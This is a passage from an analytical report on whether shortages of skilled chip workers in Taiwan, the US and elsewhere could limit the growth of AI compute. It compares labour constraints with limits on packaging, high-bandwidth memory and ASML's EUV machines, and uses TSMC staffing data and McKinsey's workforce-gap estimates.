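With an elasticity of 1, labour's share stays at 10% and a shortage of workers hardly matters. Output can never grow more than tenfold if the elasticity is 0.5, however many machines the company buys. In that case, if the company had ten times as many machines and pay matched the value of an extra worker, labour's share would rise from 10% to just over half. A small wage bill today is consistent with all three rows.

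The mentoring model makes the strictest assumption, an elasticity of zero, and relaxes it only by letting output per worker grow 5% a year. This is probably too strict for much of the work in a fab. Machines have replaced people most successfully in repetitive tasks with known rules. The Japanese fab that Appleyard visited in the 1990s already moved wafers between equipment areas automatically and loaded most machine settings from a bar code. Its operators still wrote logs by hand, which kept them close enough to the equipment to notice problems early. According to the Samsung engineer, today's leading-edge fabs run automatically except for machine maintenance and repair.

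TSMC's staff records show a similar division. TSMC's *Human Capital* lists 17,169 technicians and 19,645 professionals, a category separate from managers and assistant engineers, at the end of 2015. Ten years later the company had 24,917 technicians and 44,690 professionals, and its wafer output had risen by 71%. Wafer output per technician therefore rose by 18%, while output per professional fell by 25%. TSMC appears to have replaced some routine labour with machines but needed more engineers per wafer as chips became harder to make. Some professionals work on future technologies rather than current output, so the number of professionals overstates how many engineers TSMC needs to run its fabs.

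If that pattern continues, the relevant limit is the supply of experienced engineers, and the model's longer training times are more realistic. Automating engineering work, perhaps with AI, would change this.

### TSMC's growth from 2015 to 2025

TSMC's records cover a decade of strong demand. The figures for 2015 wafers and revenue come from TSMC's *Letter to Shareholders*.

| | 2015 | 2025 | Change over ten years | Yearly change |
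|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees at year end | 45,272 | 90,557 | 2.0-fold | +7% |
| Wafers shipped (12-inch equivalents) | 8.8 million | 15.0 million | 1.7-fold | +5.5% |
| Revenue | $26.6 billion | $122.4 billion | 4.6-fold | +16.5% |
| Wafers per employee | 194 | 166 | −14% | −1.5% |
| Revenue per employee | $588,000 | $1.35 million | 2.3-fold | +9% |

Under the model's main assumptions, TSMC would have had 17 times as many experienced staff after ten years, but its workforce only doubled. Between 2022 and 2025, its number of permanent employees grew fastest in 2022, by 12%, about a third of the model's rate. Thirteenfold growth by 2034 would therefore require far faster hiring than TSMC managed over that decade.

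Weak demand explains much of the slow growth as well as a labour limit would, because a chip maker has no reason to train people for wafers that nobody has ordered. TSMC had capacity for more than 17 million wafers in 2025 and shipped 15 million, in a year when sales outside AI were only starting to recover. The low attrition and the rejected interns also suggest that staff were not the company's tightest limit. A decade in which TSMC tried to expand as fast as possible and failed for lack of engineers would be much stronger evidence of a labour limit, but there hasn't been one.

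The records are more useful for checking the assumption that output per worker grows 5% a year. Wafers per employee fell. Revenue per employee grew faster than 5% a year, but most of that gain came from more valuable wafers, with revenue per wafer rising 2.7-fold, and the model already counts faster chips separately. If the decline in wafers per employee replaces the 5% gain, compute output in the worked example grows about 830-fold by 2034 instead of 1,500-fold.

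The decline may exaggerate the problem. Advanced wafers take more steps to make than older ones, and TSMC has been staffing new plants in several countries before they reach full production. Wafers per employee rose by about 8% in 2025, as shipments recovered faster than hiring. However, the employee count leaves out contractors. An average of 57,737 contractors entered TSMC's sites each day in 2025, some to build new fabs, and a faster expansion would need more of them too.

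TSMC's history supports the idea that compute can grow much faster than the workforce. If its staff grew by 7% a year until 2034 and the model's other three assumptions held, compute output would still rise about 215-fold, or 1.8-fold a year. The world's total would reach about 3e32 FLOP, roughly a tenth of what the present trend would produce. Almost all of that growth would come from faster chips and from shifting wafers from phones and computers to AI. Once AI's share reached 60%, there would be little room to shift more, and growth would slow to about 1.5-fold a year unless chip makers trained engineers faster.

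## Where chip workers are short

TSMC's past growth can't show whether enough skilled workers were available, because demand was never strong enough to test the supply. Vacancies, late fab openings and employers' statements are more direct evidence. Employers' statements are easy to find but hard to interpret. A company that complains of a shortage may want public money for training, easier visas or more applicants at the wages it already pays, and it may still be meeting its production plans.

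Most of the numbers on worker shortages come from the United States, where the government has subsidised new fabs and several organisations have estimated who will staff them. Karsten and Koslosky estimate that the country had only 12% of world wafer fabrication in 2023, and US fabs made almost none of the leading AI processors at the time. A US shortage could therefore seriously damage American plans but have little effect on AI compute.

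### Engineers, technicians and builders

The US chip industry employed about 345,000 people in 2023, according to Karsten and Koslosky. Roughly 236,000 of them made chips or the machines that fabs use. Scientists and engineers are 39% of the fabrication workforce. If machine makers have a similar mix, the United States has around 90,000 scientists and engineers in these jobs, only some of whom are process and yield engineers.

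Only about 1,500 engineers and 1,000 technicians join the US chip industry each year, according to McKinsey's *Reimagining labor to close the expanding US semiconductor talent gap*. Employers told the US Bureau of Industry and Security in 2023 that an engineer from outside the industry typically needs one to two years of training on top of a degree.

An inflow of 1,500 may not even replace the engineers who retire. SEMI's *The National Network for Microelectronics Education*, from the chip industry's international trade association, puts 30% of the workforce over the age of 50. SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer From RTL to Silicon* puts a third of US chip workers over 55. They can't both be right about the same workforce, but even SEMI's lower figure implies that about 2% will retire each year over the next 15 years, or 1,800 of the 90,000. That is well within the 5% yearly attrition the mentoring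 model assumes, but retirees are often the people best able to teach.

American chip companies make up much of the shortfall with workers from abroad. Karsten and Koslosky report that 22% of the industry's engineers and software developers were not US citizens in 2022, and that international students earned six in ten advanced degrees in relevant subjects in 2024.

The best available data, from 2022, show a fairly small shortage. That year, 5% of US chip engineering jobs were unfilled, and chip manufacturers were short of about 13,000 workers, including 7,000 engineers. The shortfall was under 4% of the industry's workforce, at a time when American employers of all kinds were struggling to hire. More recent evidence is mostly opinion. In a 2026 survey, 73% of chip employers reported significant difficulty filling engineering jobs. Hiring may well be harder than in 2022, but the survey doesn't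 show how much wafer production was lost as a result.

Karsten and Koslosky note that industry advocates were already citing the same shortages as today in 1999, when they asked Congress to admit more skilled immigrants. The world's chip makers have expanded enormously since then. The shortages did not stop that growth but may have slowed it, which is much harder to detect.

Technicians and machine operators hold nearly half of all foundry jobs, and 82% of those jobs required no more than a high school diploma in 2022. Colleges can train them quickly. A ten-day course in Arizona, developed with Intel and TSMC, has produced more than 900 graduates, nearly as many as McKinsey's annual figure for new technicians nationwide. But a survey found that a sizable share of the graduates were still looking for work, because employers had slowed hiring and said little about when it would resume.

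Those graduates may have lacked the experience that employers wanted, and a ten-day course doesn't make anyone a full technician. Still, a lack of entry-level applicants is unlikely to have been holding back the fabs at that point. Participants in a May 2025 CSET roundtable were also less worried about a shortage of technicians than about a shortage of people with advanced degrees. According to TechEd Magazine, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 11% more semiconductor processing technicians in 2034 than in 2024, or only about 1% a year.

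Construction workers are a separate problem because a fab needs them before it employs anyone else. They put up the building, install the cleanroom, and connect each machine to power, gas, water and chemicals. American electricians usually train for four or five years, and few have worked in a cleanroom. Karsten and Koslosky cite reports that a lack of skilled tradespeople, particularly electricians and pipefitters with cleanroom experience, delayed major projects in Arizona and Ohio and pushed them over budget.

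This is better evidence than a survey of employers because it ties missing workers to a late factory. But it covers only one phase of a project, in places that had built few fabs at this scale. When the work ends, the crews may move to other industries, and the next project then has to train new ones. If chip output keeps growing fast, steady construction would keep the crews together and gradually ease this shortage.

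### From a finished design to mass production

A company can print one chip design millions of times. If TSMC doubles its output of an existing Nvidia processor, it needs more machines and people to run them, but Nvidia doesn't need to design the chip again. A shortage of designers would therefore slow improvements in computing speed per chip and reduce the variety of chips, but the number of wafers could keep growing.

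The number of designers is also harder to estimate. If both counts cover the same companies, subtracting the 236,000 manufacturing and machinery workers from the 345,000 total leaves about 110,000 people in design and all other roles. According to SemiAnalysis, Siemens argues that demand for engineers' hours in chip design is growing faster than new engineers arrive, but Siemens sells software that saves designers' time. Computer science jobs appear easier to fill, since only 33% of employers in the 2026 survey reported significant difficulty with them, less than half the share for engineering jobs.

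Much work remains after a chip's design is finished. In *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline*, Negele examined the path from tape-out to mass production for GPUs, the type of AI processor that Nvidia sells. Tape-out is when the design team sends its final layout to the factory. For chips made with existing manufacturing technologies, Negele estimated how long each step takes and listed ways to speed it up. He concluded that design companies could probably speed up the process by spending more on it than currently makes commercial sense.

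The steps depend on engineers to very different degrees:

| Step after tape-out | What mainly sets the time |
|---|---|
| Making the masks, the patterned plates used to print the chip | Machine time |
| Running the first wafers through the fab | Machine time, over months |
| Switching on the first chips and finding faults | Engineers |
| Correcting the design and ordering new masks | Engineers, then machine time again |
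| Stress tests for reliability | Mostly fixed test periods |
| Raising the yield for mass production | Engineers, who must wait for each batch |

A shortage of good engineers can do the most harm in finding and correcting faults, because each error they miss may require another run through the fab. Intel's Ice Lake server chip is an extreme example. Intel first switched it on in December 2018 but had to revise it many times before it fully worked, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor*. Intel launched it 28 months later, in April 2021, and shipped it in large numbers only in the second half of that year. By comparison, an AI chip for cars typically takes 12 to 18 months to go from tape-out to volume production, according to Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles.

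Negele's conclusion is some evidence against a hard labour limit at this stage. If more spending would speed up the work, companies are choosing the present pace because going faster would cost more than it would earn them. They could, for instance, pay a fab to process their test wafers first, or prepare several versions of a design at once. But "resources" can include engineers, and a company that hires them from a competitor speeds up its own chip at the competitor's expense.

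Some companies can already design chips very quickly. Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* reports that OpenAI and Broadcom took their Jalapeño chip from initial design to tape-out in nine months, partly with help from OpenAI's own models. OpenAI believes this is the fastest development of an advanced chip of its type. Jalapeño is one well-funded project, so it doesn't show that there are enough designers for every company that wants its own chip.

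A delay at this stage would also reduce compute much less than a halt in fab expansion. In the mentoring model, new designs raise computing speed per wafer 1.35-fold a year. At that rate, if every new chip arrived six months late, each wafer would provide about 14% less computing power than it would have on schedule. The loss would stay at 14% unless the delays kept growing.

### How McKinsey arrived at 157,000 missing workers

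The most widely quoted estimate for the United States projects a shortfall of 127,000 to 157,000 chip workers by 2030. McKinsey published it in July 2026 with the SEMI Foundation, SEMI's training arm, and the National Network for Microelectronics Education, a federally funded programme that the foundation runs.

Quinn's *McKinsey Study Puts New Numbers on U.S. Chip Workforce Challenge* reports that companies have announced more than $390 billion of investment that they expect to bring into operation between 2026 and 2030. McKinsey estimates that these projects need 189,000 additional full-time workers: 104,000 engineers, 73,000 technicians and 12,000 computer scientists. It expects 62,000 workers to be available, which leaves 127,000 jobs unfilled.

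The upper figure probably comes from leaving out new training programmes. Quinn reports that programmes funded under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip making, should add about 31,000 workers. Without them, supply falls to 31,000 and the gap rises to 158,000, almost exactly the top of the published range. If so, the range covers only uncertainty about these programmes. McKinsey holds demand at 189,000 workers throughout, although companies often postpone fabs.

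McKinsey's *Closing the Semiconductor Talent Gap* (2024) explains the method more fully, for an earlier version of the estimate. It estimates demand by taking a database of planned fabs and applying a number of staff per unit of wafer capacity. For supply, it assumes that the number of engineering and technician graduates grows by 2% a year, that 52% of engineering graduates take engineering jobs, and that 3% of those join the chip industry. On these assumptions, 1,560 of every 100,000 engineering graduates would work on chips.

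The result depends heavily on that 3% share. If chip companies attracted 6% of new engineers, the number of graduates entering the industry would double even if universities trained no more students. McKinsey held the share constant, so its model doesn't account for graduates responding to better pay or more job openings. The 2026 analysis found the same 3% share. The Washington Examiner's *157,000 workers short* (2026), an opinion column sympathetic to the analysis, accordingly describes the gap as what happens if the country keeps producing talent as it does now.

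The earlier version also suggests that engineers are harder to supply than technicians. McKinsey expected demand for 75,000 technicians between 2024 and 2029. It estimated a supply of about 7,000 without new programmes and 123,000 with them, which meant a shortage of nearly 70,000 without the programmes and a surplus with them. For engineers, the programmes would raise supply only from 11,000 to 29,000 against demand for 88,000, leaving a gap of at least 59,000 even if everything went well. McKinsey's *Seeking wafer makers* adds that programmes might not improve the supply of engineers until 2028.

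Published estimates of the US gap have risen:

| Estimate | Additional workers needed | Shortfall | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor Industry Association, 2023 | 115,000 | 67,000 | 2030 |
| McKinsey, 2024 | About 163,000 | 59,000 to 146,000 | 2029 |
| McKinsey and partners, 2026 | 189,000 | 127,000 to 157,000 | 2030 |

*Chipping Away* (2023), by the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies, compares the number of students completing academic programs with new and replacement job openings. SIA and McKinsey disagree about which workers the industry will need most. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) cites projected openings for 134,300 technicians and 69,000 engineers, whereas McKinsey's 2026 figures have more engineers than technicians. Counting replacements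 for people who leave probably explains part of the difference. Government estimates of growth are lower still. Karsten and Koslosky cite a Bureau of Industry and Security estimate of 70,000 extra jobs by 2032.

Actual employment has been falling. *The State of the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce (2026 Benchmark Report)* (2026), from the recruitment company AMTEC, reports that jobs in making semiconductors and other electronic components fell 8%, from about 401,000 in 2023 to 368,400 in March 2026. The category is broader than chips, and most of the new fabs are not open yet. But the industry would need to add 189,000 jobs in five years to meet McKinsey's demand figure.

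The 157,000 figure is therefore a scenario rather than a count of advertised vacancies. Karsten and Koslosky searched job advertisements, using an LLM to help remove irrelevant text, and found 3,441 US postings for semiconductor manufacturing jobs between January 2023 and April 2025. Their filter was deliberately narrow, and one posting can cover several hires. TSMC and Samsung had few postings that met the criteria because their new plants had not yet hired most of their staff.

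A scenario can still be a useful warning. TechEd Magazine reports that McKinsey and its partners cautioned that shortages could delay fab openings and slow production growth. If companies can't find the workers, they will postpone fabs, which will delay both the output and the demand for workers. The shortage would then show up as lost production rather than unfilled jobs.

Arizona appears to have enough capable people to fill its chip jobs, if employers can recruit them from other industries. McKinsey projects that the state will lack 5,900 engineers and 4,200 technicians through 2030. Quinn reports that employers could close both gaps by recruiting about 5% of people in jobs similar to chip engineering and 2% of those in jobs similar to the technicians'. That implies a pool of almost 120,000 engineers and over 200,000 technicians. The recruits would need training, and their current employers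 in aerospace and defence may try to keep them.

### What TSMC says about talent in Taiwan

Taiwan matters far more to AI compute. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) reports that the island has over 90% of the world's most advanced chip capacity and 87% of TSMC's employees. TSMC has set up 57 chip programmes at 17 Taiwanese universities to maintain the supply of graduates.

AsiaOne's *TSMC boss frets about shortages of talent, water in Taiwan* (2026), a Reuters story of 12 June 2026, quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying that "what we still lack most is talent". Taiwanese executives have long complained of shortages of water, power, labour, land and talent. Wei said that government plans to connect the island's reservoirs might free him from worrying about land, water or electricity.

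Wei is better placed than almost anyone to know what limits TSMC, but he also had good reason to emphasise problems the government could help with. He was speaking at the opening of a science park in a largely rural county, with Taiwan's president present, and he called for more training and for ways to keep people in the area. He did not say how many vacancies there were or name any production line that lacked staff.

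In 2025 TSMC passed over many eligible interns and lost few of its staff, which fits poorly with a desperate shortage. Demand has strengthened since then, so the shortage Wei described may be new. He may also have meant exceptional engineers, whom a company can lack even while it turns away ordinary applicants. Rising overtime, machines idle for lack of crews, or fabs that opened late even though all their equipment was installed would help to confirm a shortage.

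The size of the worker pool is a simpler reason to take the concern seriously. The SEMI Foundation projects that the chip industry will need 2.6 million workers worldwide by 2030, including 146,000 in Taiwan. TSMC already has about 79,000 people there. If it keeps growing by 7% a year and keeps the same share of its staff in Taiwan, it will have about 110,000 there by the end of 2030, or three-quarters of the projected 146,000. The foundation may be defining the industry narrowly, but the thirteenfold growth in the mentoring model would still give TSMC about eight times as many people by 2034 as the foundation projects for Taiwan's whole chip industry in 2030.

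TSMC could place more of its growth abroad, but its experienced managers are mostly Taiwanese too. Its co-chief operating officer, Y.J. Mii, said at a forum on 15 September 2026 that the company's overseas expansion faces a gap in talent management (Chen, 2026). Patel and colleagues count 26 Taiwanese among TSMC's 30 core executives, and 88% of its managers are Taiwanese. A foreign plant needs managers who understand both the company's methods and the local workforce, and a recruit can't learn both on a short course. Mii's remark is an executive's opinion and isn't backed by a measured loss of output.

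### Moving TSMC's skills to Arizona

TSMC's plants near Phoenix are the best-documented attempt to move leading-edge chip skills to another country. TSMC had tried something similar in 1996, when it set up a fab called WaferTech in Washington state. Its founder, Morris Chang, later said the company had run into problems there with costs, people and culture. Patel and colleagues write that TSMC took four years to get the fab running normally, and that its profit margin on identical products stayed 20% to 25% below the Taiwanese level.

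TSMC announced the Arizona project in 2020 and planned to reach full production in 2024, but it postponed that date, blaming a lack of skilled workers in the state. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Arizona achieves production yields similar to those at its fabs* points out that Intel, which also has fabs in Arizona, never made the same complaint. Intel had been there for decades and had its own trained staff and contractors who knew its methods, but TSMC couldn't easily use those workers.

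At that stage the project mainly needed people to finish the building and install equipment. Many chip companies hire one contractor to deliver the whole plant, but TSMC divides the work into separate contracts and coordinates them itself. American contractors had to learn this system, which TSMC's Taiwanese contractors already knew. TSMC eventually brought in long-standing partners from Taiwan, and Patel and colleagues count three Taiwanese companies among the five main contractors. They also found that permits take about twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan. The shortage of workers was therefore only one cause of the delay.

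The delay was modest. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026) reports that the first fab began mass production in the last quarter of 2024, less than five years after the announcement and within the usual three to five years for a new fab. The shortage of workers in Arizona clearly caused trouble, but it appears to have delayed TSMC by only months, and TSMC could keep expanding in Taiwan in the meantime.

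TSMC sent more than 1,000 engineers from Taiwan on three-year assignments to run its Arizona plant. By May 2026 many were nearing the end of their contracts, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026), which predicted that the shortage would persist because few local people had chip manufacturing experience. TSMC might extend some of the assignments. It was also struggling to get visas for foreign staff.

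In October 2024, the head of TSMC's American division told a webinar that the share of usable chips from early production in Arizona was about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan, according to a participant cited in Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024). TSMC doesn't publish these figures, so outsiders can't check the comparison.

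Patel and colleagues give two reasons for caution. First, TSMC had already been mass-producing chips with this 4-nanometre process in Taiwan for more than two years, so engineers there had solved most of the problems before the transfer. Second, much of Arizona's early output consisted of small chips of around 100 square millimetres, while a plant in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, was making Nvidia processors close to 800 square millimetres. A larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. In a simple model where defects fall at random, the share of working chips is

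e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. With one defect for every ten square centimetres, 90% of the small chips would work but only 45% of the large ones. Identical engineering skill could therefore produce a far bigger difference than four points. If the "comparable" plants were making similar small chips, this objection disappears, but the advantage of a mature process remains.

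The Arizona operation's finances also improved. It lost about $1.25 billion over four years and then made a profit of $514 million in 2025, its first full year of mass production. Profit is a weak measure of workers' skill, since grants, the choice of products and problems at suppliers also affect it. After an outage at a gas plant run by the supplier Linde, impure gas reached the fab and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars. Patel and colleagues cite an estimate that the site's quarterly profit fell from $140 million to $1.4 million. TSMC's own staff normally run the gas systems in Taiwan, but in Arizona the company depended on Linde's workers.

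TSMC is now expanding the site faster. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company would start moving equipment into the second fab in the fourth quarter of 2026 and into the third in September 2027, and that it had begun preparing the ground for a fourth. Focus Taiwan expects mass production at the second fab in the second half of 2027.

So TSMC can transfer its skills abroad, at least for a process it has already mastered, if it sends enough of its own staff. Because the Taiwanese engineers were there throughout, the yields don't show that Americans with no chip experience learned the job quickly. They also don't show that an overseas team could develop a new process, which TSMC still does mainly in Taiwan. Yields will be a better test of local workers' skills as the first assignments end and local staff take over more of the work.

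Sending engineers to new sites also leaves fewer for TSMC's other plants. A thousand engineers are only about 2% of the company's professional staff, but sending that many to each of ten sites in new places at once would take away more than a fifth of the staff for three years, while the Taiwanese plants were also trying to grow. Patel and colleagues thought a rumoured fab in the United Arab Emirates could have slowed the Arizona project, because both would have drawn on the same Taiwanese engineers. Additional fabs at an existing site should need fewer transfers, since the first fab's staff can help train the next.

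### Which shortages could limit AI chips worldwide

Global estimates of the shortage tend to sound worse than their details justify. Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor industry faces critical talent crisis* reports SEMI's projection that the industry must hire about a million more skilled workers by 2030, and a possible shortfall of one million. The shortfall would be that large only if the industry hired nobody. The same article gives expected shortages of 67,000 in the United States, over 100,000 engineers in Europe and more than 200,000 people in the Asia-Pacific region. These total a little under 400,000 and cover every kind of chip, including the cheap ones in cars and washing machines.

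For AI compute, what a country's chip workers make matters more than how many of them there are. South Korea has only 104,000 of the 2.6 million workers in the SEMI Foundation's projection, but SK hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory there. Korea and Taiwan together would have less than a tenth of the world's chip workers, and AI companies can't replace the output of either. A shortage of a few thousand engineers in these two places could limit AI chip production more than a shortage of 100,000 workers elsewhere.

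Europe matters to AI mainly because of ASML and its suppliers. Most of the 271,000 workers in the European total have nothing to do with EUV machines. TSMC's joint venture in Germany will make older types of chips for customers such as Bosch, so a staff shortage there would hurt car makers before it hurt AI companies. A shortage of optical specialists at ASML's suppliers would be far more serious for AI, but the European estimate doesn't count them separately from other engineers.

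Japan's projected workforce is the same size as Taiwan's, at 146,000. TSMC's first fab in Japan makes 28- and 16-nanometre chips, which are too old for leading AI processors. Japanese companies matter more to AI as suppliers of the chemicals, silicon wafers and machines that advanced fabs use everywhere. China has by far the largest projected workforce, at 700,000, but export controls keep EUV machines out of the country. More Chinese engineers would therefore add little to the world's most advanced production, although they could raise output from older machines and improve yields for China's own AI chips.

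Companies can also work around a local shortage by building elsewhere. If Arizona runs short of electricians, TSMC can build its next fab in Taiwan, and the world loses less output than Arizona does. There is no equally good alternative if Taiwan runs short of process engineers. Samsung is one of the few other companies that can make advanced chips, and Electrek reported that low yields on its 2-nanometre process had delayed Tesla's AI6 chip by about six months, to the end of 2027 at the earliest.

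## Whether other limits bind before labour

A shortage of process engineers in Taiwan reduces the supply of AI chips only if TSMC has the machines, orders and money to employ more engineers. To compare labour with the other limits, we need to know how large each one is now, how fast it is growing and how long companies take to expand it.

### Packaging, memory and processor wafers

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips took over 90% of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025 but only about 12% of advanced processor wafers. It compared what the chips needed with what the world produced. To work out what they needed, it added the growth in Nvidia's and AMD's unsold stock to the chip sales of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. It then used each chip's size, yield and memory to calculate how many wafers and how much memory these companies had taken.

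To estimate the supply of processor wafers, Epoch AI divided TSMC's revenue from 3- to 5-nanometre chips by estimated wafer prices and added the roughly 10% that other companies make, which gave 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. It estimated packaging supply at about 600,000 wafers, from analysts' estimates, and high-bandwidth memory supply at about $32 billion, from Micron's figures. Fabs make the processors about 16 weeks before the finished chips ship, and packaging happens about eight weeks before, so Epoch AI shifted the supply periods to match.

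The 12% figure is probably slightly low because it leaves out Google's and Amazon's stocks of parts. The 90% figure shows that AI companies had no other customers to outbid, but not that the packaging lines were full. Manufacturers produce high-bandwidth memory and this kind of packaging mainly for AI chips, so AI's share would be very high even if half the packaging lines stood idle. TSMC reported that its packaging was sold out through 2025 and into 2026, which is better evidence that the lines were full.

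TSMC has expanded packaging quickly. The analysts estimate its capacity at about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, reports that Nvidia has booked 800,000 to 850,000 wafers for 2026, more than half of TSMC's projected output. If Nvidia's share is between 50% and 60%, TSMC will package roughly 1.4 to 1.6 million wafers this year, well over twice the 2025 figure. By May 2026 packaging was "tight but easing", according to SemiAnalysis, as quoted in CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). It was still tight enough that analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million.

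Processor wafers went from plentiful to scarce within about a year. TSMC used about 70% of its 3-nanometre capacity in early 2025 and nearly all of it by the end of the year. CNAS reports that TSMC has delayed maintenance to produce more wafers. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could make. Customers who expect rationing tend to order more than they need, so the true gap may be smaller.

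SemiAnalysis estimates, cited by IFP, put AI's share of TSMC's 3-nanometre output at about 60% in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 12%, which also covered 4- and 5-nanometre wafers. But they cast doubt on the mentoring model's assumption that AI's share of advanced wafers climbs gradually to 60% by 2034, because AI has already reached that share on TSMC's 3-nanometre lines. TSMC can convert older lines, since its 3-, 4- and 5-nanometre processes share 85% to 90% of their tools. However, many of those older lines already make Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so converting them would reduce production of some AI chips.

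Memory looks harder to fix. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, estimated in a March 2026 interview that making enough of Nvidia's Rubin chips to draw a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large power station, takes about 61,000 processor wafers and 170,000 memory wafers. High-bandwidth memory needs three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory. CNAS adds that memory makers have gained little from denser chips over the past decade.

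Processor makers get more computing from each wafer every year. Memory makers' gains per wafer are much smaller, so they need more wafers, fabs and workers. A labour limit might therefore appear at SK hynix or Samsung before TSMC, although this is an inference from the technology, not from staffing records.

For now, memory makers mainly lack fabs. Micron said in December 2025 that it could meet only half to two-thirds of demand. Samsung plans to raise its output of high-bandwidth memory by nearly 50% by the end of 2026, but it has about a fifth of the market, so this would add about 10% to world supply. SK hynix and Micron don't expect mass production at their new fabs until at least 2027, and SK hynix's chief executive has said the shortage could last until 2030.

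### ASML's machines

Makers of advanced processors and memory need EUV machines from ASML. In its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at around 65 standard machines. It planned 30% more for 2027 and was studying another 30% for 2028. That would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, according to Morningstar's *ASML Earnings*.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that planned supply for both years would not fully meet demand, and that the company was looking for ways to add more (Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026)). ASML started building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September.

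Patel calculated that producing a gigawatt of chips a year takes about three and a half EUV machines. A gigawatt requires 55,000 3-nanometre wafers, and each goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The memory and the remaining processor wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it can do nearly 600,000 passes a year.

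We can use Patel's ratio to compare ASML's plans with the 2.5-fold yearly growth in sales of AI computing power. The next table starts with 275 machines, the middle of Patel's estimate, at the beginning of 2026 and assumes that ASML keeps raising its output by 30% a year after 2028. It converts gigawatts into chips using two figures from Epoch AI: an H100 and its supporting equipment draw 1,700 watts, and computing power per watt improves about 28% a year. It also assumes that every EUV machine works on AI chips.

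| Year | EUV machines in service | AI chips they could make in a year | In H100-equivalents | Additions on the 2.5-fold trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 535 | 150 GW | 400 million | 210 million |
| 2029 | 680 | 190 GW | 640 million | 520 million |
| 2030 | 860 | 250 GW | 1 billion | 1.3 billion |
| 2034 | 2,400 | 670 GW | 7.7 billion | 51 billion |

From about 2030, the trend requires more new compute each year than ASML's machines can support. If additions follow the trend until then and are limited by the machines afterwards, the world's total by 2034 would be about 1.1e33 FLOP, roughly a third of the 3e33 on the trend. If ASML's output stayed at 110 machines a year from 2028, the total would be about 8e32. The main case of the mentoring model gave 1.4e33, and the inputs are too rough to tell whether machines or labour would be the tighter limit. Under either limit, the total would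 be hundreds of times below 1e36.

The ceiling could be higher because Patel left out gains in the speed of each machine, which have been large, or lower because some of the capacity will still go to phones and computers. Chip makers could also produce AI chips on older 7-nanometre lines, which can work without EUV. Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100 is about a third as fast as a B100 in 16-bit arithmetic, but Patel thinks the practical gap is much wider, because a large model has to run on hundreds of chips and loses speed whenever data moves between them.

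Part of ASML's limit may be a shortage of skilled people. Each machine contains about 18 high-precision mirrors and lenses, mostly from the German company Carl Zeiss, so making 65 machines a year requires about 1,200 of them. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work, and he doubts that anyone could train more of them quickly. ASML's planned growth of 30% a year is close to the 33% that the mentoring model allows when each expert trains one recruit for three years. If training an optics specialist takes five years, the staff can grow by only about 16% a year, and Zeiss would have to get the rest of the growth from better equipment and methods.

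But ASML's plans have also changed faster than any workforce could. In March, Patel expected it to make slightly more than 100 machines a year by the end of the decade, even with very aggressive expansion. Four months later, ASML was considering making 110 in 2028. Four months is too short to train a new generation of optics specialists, so low expectations of demand must have been part of the limit. Patel says that ASML's suppliers had not tried to expand on a large scale.

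TSMC is short of chipmaking equipment too. Wei told reporters in June that equipment makers blamed a lack of components from their own suppliers (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). The component shortage could mean that the suppliers have too few skilled workers or too few factories.

### Why chip makers avoid overbuilding

Chip makers could have prevented much of the current shortage by building more in 2023 and 2024. CNAS found that TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in those years than in 2022, even though spending on AI chips was already surging.

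Chipmakers had learned to be careful about expanding. During the pandemic, customers ordered the same chips from several suppliers to secure supply, and manufacturers expanded to meet demand that turned out not to exist. Memory makers have been through many such cycles, which helped reduce the industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has said he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real. The company keeps some capacity for steadier customers such as Apple, even at lower prices.

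AI companies could take over much of this risk. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, calculates that Nvidia's 2025 earnings would cover three years of TSMC's capital spending. The three and a half EUV machines needed for a gigawatt of chips cost about $1.2 billion, compared with about $50 billion for the finished data centre. Customers can therefore overcome chip makers' caution with deposits and non-cancellable orders, as Nvidia did earlier than its rivals, but they still have to wait for the fab to be built.

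The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 gave chip makers another reason to hold back. An index of chip companies' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), reported that investors worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. Lower share prices don't necessarily mean fewer orders. In mid-October, ASML said its order book was still growing every quarter and some customers wanted to order for 2029 and 2030, but it said this before shares fell sharply on 5 November.

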